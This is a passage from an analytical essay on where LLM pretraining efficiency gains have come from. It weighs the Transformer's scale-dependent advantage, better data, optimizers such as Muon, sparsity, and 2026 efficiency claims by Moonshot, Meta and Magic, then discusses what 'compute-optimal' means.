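In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues did the opposite and added improvements to an old recipe. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and found that the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together, the predicted gain was 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, and the measured gains were 3.48× and 1.80×. This fits the car-engine explanation, since a part added to an old recipe has no modern parts to clash with. But it also means the rule for combining gains may depend on the starting recipe.

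Either way, these refinements reduce compute a few-fold at most. A longer list of small changes can achieve more. Such changes made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, though not all of that speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues allow for another factor of almost ten from inventions they didn't test, including mixture-of-experts models, better tokenizers and better data. Even with that factor, the total saving at small scale would be under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

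### Changes that pay more at larger scale

They explain the missing factor by showing that the gain from some changes grows with compute. The main such change is the Transformer, whose performance improves faster with added compute than the LSTM's. Its efficiency advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in the tiny models of the ablation test. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and it kept growing as developers trained larger models.

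The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is in how developers split compute between model size and training text. Before Chinchilla, many developers followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget that Gundlach's team uses for 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. The two rules need about the same compute to reach a given performance within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but they diverge above it, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake earlier.

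| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with the Kaplan split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the post-2017 refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is equivalent to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Summaries of the paper often give other numbers because its first version extrapolated to 2025. The team's announcement of that version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, uses 2025 as the end date, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a total of 21,400×.

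All of this depends on extrapolating a long way from very small models. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by this estimate, more than seven orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they set out to explain, so the experiments are compatible with that figure but don't confirm it.

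The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure for the Chinchilla split without training any models with the Kaplan split, and they say it is unclear how many developers really followed the Kaplan rule. They used the DeepMind constants as first published. With corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 2.4× instead of 3.7×. The total would not change, because Gundlach and colleagues got the Transformer's share of 352× by dividing its full gain by the penalty for the Kaplan split. A smaller penalty would raise that share to about 550×, offsetting the smaller gain from the split.

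Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed a similar division between compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20–50× for the Transformer, 7–11× for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8–7× for sparse attention, where each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. They estimated about 1.7× each for layer normalization and rotary encoding, which they class as compute-independent. Josephson, a member of the team, put the compute-dependent share of the cumulative gain at perhaps 99% in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Multiplying the team's estimates puts that share at 86–89% on a log scale, close to the 88% in the table above.

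The estimates behind that share are rough. The upper figure for the Transformer comes from comparing one model with an ensemble of several. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also differ in their data and in many other ways.

Their experiments only partly support the division between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. Sparse attention needed almost twice as much compute as the baseline in the 50-million-parameter model and about 4% more in the 110-million-parameter model. The gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory when the finished model runs, rose from 0.67 to 0.93, where 1 would match the baseline. Both methods improved with size, as compute-dependent methods should, but neither beat the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined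 gain in the larger model. The experiments covered only two model sizes and stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so they can't show whether that decline would continue.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which it keeps rising with compute. The studies disagree widely about its size, with one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. If they are right that the gain rises with compute, 2× is too low for large models.

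### The rate depends on the reference

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress hard to measure, because the rate can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models that all use the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has among notable models. The efficiency gain over LSTMs then rises by about 63% a year, even though the recipe never changes, because LSTMs fall further behind at every larger budget. The gain over ordinary dense Transformers is 2× for every model in the series, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

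Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. To estimate how much next year's training recipe will improve on this year's, one needs this year's recipe as the reference. A rate measured against LSTMs could stay high for a decade even if developers who already use Transformers gained no new savings.

Forecasters can also easily count the same gain twice. In the example, compute grows about 17-fold over two years and the Transformer's gain over LSTMs grows about 2.7-fold, so effective compute, measured in units of LSTM training, grows about 45-fold. On the Transformer's scaling curve, 17 times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 23%. A forecaster who applies the Transformer's exponent to the whole 45-fold increase will predict a cut of 30%. This forecast counts the Transformer's steeper curve twice, because the steeper curve is also why the gain over LSTMs grows.

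The past rate is also a poor guide to progress if compute stops growing. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain along the actual path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, the halving time lengthens from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers, without which progress would look far slower still.

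This criticism applies most to studies that begin in 2012, because they include the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM's flat scaling curve can't explain the recent estimates of 6× to 60× a year, which compare Transformers with other Transformers.

### Better data

Machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the past savings came mainly from better data. In Millidge's view, forecasters count every gain that doesn't come from compute as "algorithmic progress", and so credit researchers' cleverness for gains that came from better training text. Epoch AI likewise says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the term is probably "a bit of a misnomer", since it covers better data as well.

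His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and can probably recall more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers.

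The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because training on a larger corpus also takes more compute. Millidge admits to arguing from experience without detailed evidence, but he proposes training models with an old and a new recipe on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han ran a version of this test a year later. They combined each of seven recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of the open model OLMo 2 in 2025, with each of seven corpora. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. They used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looked for the best model size at each, and kept the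 tokenizer and context length fixed. They evaluated the models on OLMES, a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe on the oldest corpus with the newest recipe on the newest corpus and found a saving of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is roughly a third of the 44-fold saving that would result if the 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe multiplied. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the measured gain was also roughly a third of the product of the individual gains.

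The credit each change gets therefore depends partly on which comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, changing the data first cuts compute 12-fold and the new recipe then cuts it another 1.25-fold, while changing the recipe first cuts compute 3.7-fold and the new data then cuts it about another 4-fold. The data contributes more in either order, but its lead over the recipe is large in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

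Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across their grid. But the grid had only one run in each cell, and independent effects on test scores don't guarantee that compute savings multiply. The direct comparison is therefore better evidence of the total saving.

The results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose. The order might well have been different on a coding test. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, even though it had the lower loss on held-out text. Patel and Han warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe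 gains, because they could tune only a few settings. They didn't test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, so the experiment covers only part of what Millidge had in mind.

### Would the data gain survive at larger scale?

Their most important caveat is that an experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure the benefit of much of the research on models since 2019. That research went into making large training runs possible, by preventing instabilities and memory problems that don't occur in small models.

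There is good evidence that small experiments hide differences between architectures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens each, to test Canon layers, a lightweight addition that mixes each token's representation with those of the three before it. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (about 8 × 10^20 FLOP), noise had largely hidden the benefit. With ten or more times as much text, the benefit appeared in every comparison, and at 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. The earlier runs, where the benefit was hard to see, used nearly 80 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget.

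The same experiments also show how much data still matters at 8 billion parameters. Canon layers raised the average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points at that size. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia runs with the same number of parameters and tokens, in which the choice among three modern corpora changed a benchmark average by up to 7 points. His own ordinary Transformer scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's on the same data and budget, which he attributes to tuning. One architectural change is weak evidence about the effect of six years of them, but good data evidently still helps at 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

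The saving from data filtering might eventually shrink. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst models at low compute, but the best once the models had at least 330 million parameters and had gone through the text enough times. A large model can apparently separate useful text from useless text by itself, so filtering only leaves it with less material.

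This reversal happens only when text is scarce relative to compute. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is one ten-thousandth of that amount. The result gives reason to expect the gain from filtering to shrink with scale, but little reason to think it has already disappeared.

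Scale also has an effect in the other direction, because old corpora are small. At 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio requires about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough. At 10^22 FLOP it requires about 180 billion, so a model would have to train on OpenWebText 20 times. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns from repetition after about four passes. At that scale, the newer corpora would be better simply because they are larger, regardless of how well they were filtered.

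### One attempt to combine the explanations

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to combine these findings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He accepts that the Transformer made a huge difference and that its advantage grew with scale. Apart from the Transformer, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes 2–3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for tricks they left out. He treats methods for handling long texts separately because he cannot quantify them.

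Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, which is 600 times less. Byrnes divides this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better and 8× from data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, but it's weak confirmation. Byrnes chose plausible factors that multiply to 600 and says he didn't check them in detail.

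Byrnes also doubts a much faster rate suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that savings had reached about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double-counting. If a developer buys more chips, for example, utilization might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Engineers who then bring it back to 60% might record a 1.5-fold improvement, even though the company is only as efficient as it was before the purchase. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, however, and Amodei has seen results that Anthropic doesn't publish. Some commenters also thought Amodei meant only the current rate, which would make his claim easier to believe.

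### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods and measure success differently. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012 and measure loss on a single corpus, so the Transformer accounts for most of the saving and better data can't contribute. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and measure test scores, which developers can choose data to improve. Both could be right about what they measured. The most plausible account is that the switch to the Transformer produced most of the saving up to about 2019, and that data has mattered at least as much as the rest of the pretraining recipe since then.

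Estimates of the gain from better data conflict. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most historical web corpora were within threefold of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new corpus. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP, and Byrnes guesses 8-fold. The estimates may differ because they rest on different old and new corpora, or because the gain is smaller at larger compute budgets.

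Running Patel and Han's grid at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would settle most of the question of what produced the past savings. They suggest a larger version of the grid. It should include a mixture-of-experts recipe and, at least at the lower budgets, a well-tuned LSTM. The models should be tested on both benchmarks and neutral text that resembles none of the corpora, because Millidge's account predicts a large data gain on the benchmarks and a much smaller one on the neutral text. Adding a corpus made by applying OpenWebText's rules to a modern crawl would separate the effect of better filtering from that of more data. If the recipe gain rises with each budget while the data gain stays flat or falls, scale-dependent changes are the better explanation for large developers' savings. Training the oldest and newest recipes on the oldest and newest corpora would take four runs at the largest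 budget. At the $34,000 per 10^22 FLOP calculated for rented A100 chips, those runs would cost about $140,000, before any tuning or repeats.

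## How much waste today's recipes still contain

When a new recipe matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute, at least 90% of the old run's compute was wasted, provided that both developers had the same goal and the old recipe was run with good settings. The waste is greater if a still better recipe exists. A developer who trains a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run uses the extra training compute on purpose. Many claimed savings fail because the old recipe was run with poor settings. If both conditions hold, the boldest claim of 2026 implies that a leading open model wasted about 98% of its training compute.

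### Optimizers and weak baselines

AdamW, the standard optimizer, averages the recent corrections to each parameter separately and divides by their typical size, so that all parameters change at a similar pace. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. A few directions usually dominate the averaged correction to a matrix, and Muon gives the weaker directions an equal share of the update. This takes some extra matrix multiplications, which are a small part of the total FLOP. Each update improves the model more, so the model needs less text to reach the same loss.

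*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, says that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW at equal compute, model size and data. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Mazarakis and colleagues, 2025) found a further advantage with large batches. A bigger batch lets more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch adds little to the update. Muon loses less efficiency at large batch sizes than AdamW does, so a developer can finish training sooner without using much more text.

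Published claims for optimizers that compete with AdamW typically range from 1.4× to 2× faster training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten carefully tuned optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best, including Muon, sped up training by about 1.4× over AdamW at the smallest size and only 1.1× at the largest. Much of the difference between the claimed and measured speedups came from weak baselines. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate (the size of the updates) in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that beat the untuned recipe by 2× might therefore be no faster than well-tuned AdamW. Some earlier comparisons also stopped before the end of training, when the ranking of two optimizers could still reverse.

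A gain of 1.1× means that AdamW wastes about 9% of its compute. If the gain kept shrinking with size, it would be negligible in a frontier model, but the experiments stop at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot used Muon for a trillion-parameter model, and *DeepSeek V4* cites faster convergence and greater stability as the reasons for using it in another very large model. These choices suggest that Muon is worth using at that scale, though stability alone could justify it, since a failed run at that size costs millions of dollars.

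### Sparsity, precision and longer tokens

A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parallel blocks, called experts, on each token, which lets it store more patterns without doing more arithmetic. Nearly all large open models already use this design, so the remaining gain comes from running a smaller share of the experts on each token.

Moonshot's team tested different levels of sparsity by keeping eight experts active and changing the total number. *Kimi K2* reports that, to reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a ratio of total to active experts of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a ratio of 8, but only 1.15 times less than one with a ratio of 32. The savings get smaller as the ratio rises, while every added expert still takes up memory. Moonshot chose 384 experts for K2, compared with 256 in the earlier DeepSeek-V3, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). K2's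 successor, K3, has 896 experts and effectively activates 16, a ratio of 56. On its product site, Kimi (2026), Moonshot says that choosing experts and keeping training stable become major problems at K3's level of sparsity.

Lower precision makes each FLOP cheaper, because a chip built for it can do roughly twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. NVIDIA used a 4-bit format to pretrain a 2026 model with about 3 billion active parameters on over 20 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rounding does some harm, and in fitted scaling laws it acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. If it had the same effect as removing a tenth of the parameters from a model like Chinchilla, the developer would need about 11% more compute to make up the loss, according to the corrected formula. The compute-equivalent gain would be 0.9, but with chips running twice as fast,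 the cost of training would still fall by a factor of 1.8.

Longer tokens can also save compute. Training compute depends on the number of tokens, so a model that processes four characters per token gets through four times as much text per FLOP as one that processes single characters. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* argues that this accounts for much of the advantage of ordinary tokenizers over raw bytes, and examines whether training could get the same benefit without changing the tokenizer.

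### Data and reinforcement learning

Patel and Han's experiment suggests that better text produced large savings in the past. It is harder to tell whether today's data still contains a lot of waste, because developers rarely publish what they train on. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters that was trained on fewer tokens and a better data mixture than its predecessor. Its developer calls the results competitive with leading open models. But the developer also changed the architecture, so comparing the two models can't show how much the better data saved.

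Moonshot tested synthetic data more directly. Its researchers trained an early version of K2 further on the same body of knowledge in three ways, then tested it with short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after training on the original text ten times, 27.4% after training on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten different rewrites once each. All three methods used about the same amount of training, but generating the rewrites took additional compute. The test measured only factual recall, and the gain of about five percentage points can't be converted into a compute saving without a scaling curve for each method.

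In reinforcement learning, a recipe can waste compute by improving the model slowly or by limiting how good it can get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 chip-hours comparing recipes and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Some choices, such as how to average the error over a batch, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. With their combined recipe, they could forecast the course of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its early part.

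The ceiling makes a single figure for the gain misleading. Two invented recipes illustrate this, one with a ceiling of 60% on some test and the other with a ceiling of 50%. Each reaches half of its ceiling after 10,000 chip-hours, and the remaining gap closes in the simplest way the S-shaped formula allows.

| Target score | Recipe with 60% ceiling | Recipe with 50% ceiling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
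| 30% | 10,000 chip-hours | 15,000 chip-hours | 1.5 |
| 45% | 30,000 chip-hours | 90,000 chip-hours | 3 |
| 55% | 110,000 chip-hours | never | no finite value |

A short experiment would show a modest advantage for the first recipe and miss the fact that the second can never catch up.

### Adding up small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun shows that many small changes can combine into a large speed-up on a fixed task. The first run took about 45 minutes on eight chips, and 82 improvements made it 33 times faster, cutting it to under a minute and a half. Contestants measured each improvement against the previous record, so the individual gains multiply to give the total, and they average only 4.4% each.

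Much of that progress is specific to the task. In a run this short, the first few hundred updates matter a lot, and a trick that speeds up the start may barely help a run that lasts months. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Magic also found that it could delete some features that most language models share without harming performance at large scale. Muon, which became known through the speedrun, does carry over to large models and has been used to train some of the largest open ones.

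Gains from separate papers are harder to combine because each paper usually measures its change against its own baseline. Five changes that each save 1.3× would together save 3.7× if their effects were independent. If two of them fix the same problem, for example by both preventing unstable updates, the second adds nothing and the total is 2.9×. Partial overlap among all five can reduce the total further.

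| Assumption about the five changes | Total gain if each is really 1.3× | Total gain if each is really 1.1× |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Two are the same saving | 2.9× | 1.5× |
| The first works fully, the other four at half strength | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Each works at half the strength of the one before | 1.7× | 1.2× |

"Half strength" means half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The right-hand column assumes that weak baselines inflated each gain from 1.1× to 1.3×. If the gains also combine at only half strength, an advertised 3.7× could turn out to be 1.3× or less. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues had a similar shortfall, so a list of published improvements is poor evidence of how much compute a developer could save by adopting them all. Comparing complete recipes avoids having to multiply separate gains.

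### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark

*Kimi K3* (2026) reports about a 2.5× improvement in scaling efficiency over K2 for Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The two models' reports came out a year apart, so this is consistent with the roughly twofold yearly saving in the best-controlled comparisons of older recipes. Moonshot measured the improvement itself, but against a recent and strong recipe.

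The 2.5× is the combined effect of several changes. K3 uses more experts and replaces most of its attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. It also adds Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the residuals improve loss slightly but consistently and add about 4% to training compute. They save compute only if reaching the same loss without them would take more than 4% extra. Raschka thinks most of the other architectural changes are meant to make the finished model cheaper to run.

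The attention gain may also not fully carry over to other settings. *Complex KDA* (2026) describes scaling runs in which small models that mix this kind of layer with ordinary attention lost part of their advantage over the Transformer when trained on far more text than is optimal. The fitted exponents don't clearly show the same decline, so the loss may not matter for large models.

Meta makes a bigger claim for Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new recipe matches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta got this figure by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, so the saving at full size is an extrapolation.

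The size of Meta's gain also depends on the baseline. Magic reads Meta's results as a gain of 3.3× over Kimi K2, compared with tenfold over Llama 4 Maverick. If both figures are right, Maverick needed at least three times as much compute as K2 for the same result, and much of Meta's tenfold gain came from catching up with methods that others already had. The 3.3× is therefore the better measure of the waste in a good 2025 recipe.

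Outsiders can't check either number. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, in October 2026. Anyone can use a model's weights to test how good it is, but calculating a saving also requires the number of training tokens.

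### Magic's tenfold claim

On 8 September 2026 Magic claimed that its training recipe was more than ten times as efficient as those of leading open base models, and in some comparisons the gain is far larger. Magic trained four models, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, and fitted a curve to their losses. It then measured the losses of four open models on the same text and used the curve to calculate its compute-equivalent gain over each.

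The loss is measured in bits per byte, so the models' different tokenizers don't distort it. A model that gives high probability to what comes next in a text could also compress that text, and bits per byte is the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Magic's third model both reach 0.202 bits per byte on private code, which would shrink a 1,000-byte file to about 202 bits.

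The code test uses Magic's own codebase and private codebases that Magic acquired from other start-ups. The research test uses recent papers with few citations. The reasoning test uses step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions, and Magic kept only those with correct answers.

| Held-out text | Gain over DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
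|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29× | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24× | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers only | 62× | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Mathematics papers only | 12× | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72× | 127× | 58× | 15× |

The arithmetic is consistent with public figures. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to Willison (2026), and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A 48th of that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the compute Magic says it used to match the model, about half of GPT-3's. If Magic's gains over K2 on code and reasoning are right, dividing them by Moonshot's 2.5× would make Magic's recipe 12 to 23 times as compute-efficient as K3's.

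The differences between subjects are the best reason to doubt that this saving is general. A better optimizer should help about equally with computer science and mathematics papers, yet the gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly six times larger for computer science than for mathematics. Magic's stated aim is to automate coding and AI research, and it deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. Training on more text like that in the test lowers the loss on that test without extra compute, but leaves less of the training run for other text. The reasoning results raise the same doubt. Nemotron 3 Ultra is far better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting Kimi K3's solutions, although the two are nearly equal on code and research papers, probably because they trained on different data.

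Copied test material is a smaller worry. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that a model trained on even one copy of a mathematics test can reach a lower loss on that test than the irreducible loss of a model trained without it. Magic removed documents that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data or had too much wording in common with it. This would miss paraphrases, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) finds are common for public benchmarks. But private code and obscure recent papers are much less likely to have such duplicates.

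Small errors in the loss matter more because the curves are so flat. On private code, Magic's last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss only from 0.202 to 0.194. If the test put DeepSeek V4 Pro at a disadvantage of 0.004 bits per byte, or 2%, the real gain would be about 15×, not 48×. Magic had another company, Fireworks, check the losses of the open models, which should rule out mistakes in running them, but the test text could still happen to suit Magic's training data.

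That last step is also smaller than expected from the earlier ones. The two previous tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss on code by 0.024 and 0.020, and the last one lowered it by 0.008. The last increase also brought less than half the improvement of the step before on research papers and mathematical reasoning. Magic's compute labels are rounded, so the last increase may have been less than tenfold. If it wasn't, the recipe's advantage may be shrinking with scale, in which case Magic's estimate that DeepSeek's recipe would need over $100 million to match its largest model would be too high.

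Some of the gap isn't waste. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on about 650 tokens per active parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which reduces the compute needed to run it. If we treat it as a dense model with 49 billion parameters, the corrected formula implies that the best split between parameters and training tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute. This probably overstates the effect, because the inactive experts also hold knowledge. Applying both the full factor of three and the 2% disadvantage on the test would reduce the 48-fold gain to about fivefold.

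The saving in money may also be smaller than the saving in FLOP. Magic puts the cost of matching DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips, or roughly $25,000 per 10^22 FLOP. The run on older GH200 chips described earlier cost $15,000 for the same amount of compute. Magic may pay more per chip-hour or use its chips less fully. Its FLOP figures may also be too low, because they come from the 6ND shortcut, which would miss any extra arithmetic in its architecture or training objective.

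Magic credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Thirty changes that each improved efficiency by 8% would together improve it tenfold, so the headline figure doesn't require a single large discovery. But the changes must keep working together at scale, and outsiders can't test whether they do because Magic hasn't published the recipe. For now, the evidence supports a two- to threefold saving over good open recipes from 2025, and makes a larger one plausible for code and technical text. How much waste remains in the recipes behind Claude, Gemini and GPT is unknown because their developers don't release the base models. Those developers may already have found many of the same savings.

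## What a compute-efficient optimum would be

Any estimate of wasted compute depends on what counts as optimal, and the claim that AI training is "far from optimal" can refer to at least three different optimums. The first is the best split of a compute budget between model size and training text within a given training recipe. The second is the best known recipe, meaning the one that reaches a given result with the least compute. The third, and most demanding, is the least compute with which any method, including those not yet invented, could reach that result.

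### Near one optimum and far from another

Developers don't need to find the best split precisely, because the loss changes little around it. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a model twice the best size for the budget, on half as much text, wastes about 16% of the compute. A model half the best size wastes about the same. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports a similar result for the shape of a network. In the DeepMind models, any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180 keeps the reducible loss within 5% of its minimum. But with the exponent of one sixth that the same theory predicts, removing a 5% excess takes about a third more compute.

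A good split can't make up for a poor recipe. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM at its best split needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. A developer of LSTMs could still have truthfully called that run optimal.

The best split between model size and training data also changes with the recipe. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard Transformer did best with 5 training tokens per parameter in its experiments, while modified versions needed 6 to 8. When one modified version was trained with the standard version's settings, its advantage no longer grew with compute.

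The best recipe known so far is attainable, since somebody has used it. A method that needs the least possible compute may exist without anyone ever finding it, and the search could use more compute than the method would save.

### What the learner may know beforehand

The least compute needed to produce a model is undefined until someone specifies what the learner may know at the start. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but copying its 70 billion finished parameters takes no arithmetic, so loading the file would be the most efficient method if every method were allowed.

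Theorists often deal with this by fixing the method first and then drawing the task at random, so that nobody can build the answer into the method. That doesn't work for English, because there is only one English, and today's models already contain much of what people know about it. So the definition has to include the starting point explicitly.

| What the learner starts with | Compute to count | What the optimum measures |
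|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | None | The cost of copying |
| A stronger model's outputs | The student's training, plus any text the teacher writes for it | How cheaply a follower can catch up |
| Human-written text and published methods | The whole run, plus any models that write or filter the training text | How cheaply a developer can build the capability without an existing model |
| Human-written text only | All of that, plus the experiments behind the recipe | What it costs to invent the capability |

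Distillation comes close to the optimum for a learner that already has a teacher, but may be far from it for a learner that has only human-written text. Training data can also supply knowledge that someone else's compute produced, as when a developer filters text with a classifier or trains on another model's solutions. A recent copy of the web does this too, because it contains text by earlier models, though nobody can count the compute behind that text.

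A learner can also reuse trained weights. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which copying the trained layers of a small model into a larger one gave a 50% speed-up. As with a teacher, the compute used to train the small model counts toward the total unless the learner already has that model. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues enlarge the model within a single run and count every operation, so their total includes the compute used while the model was small.

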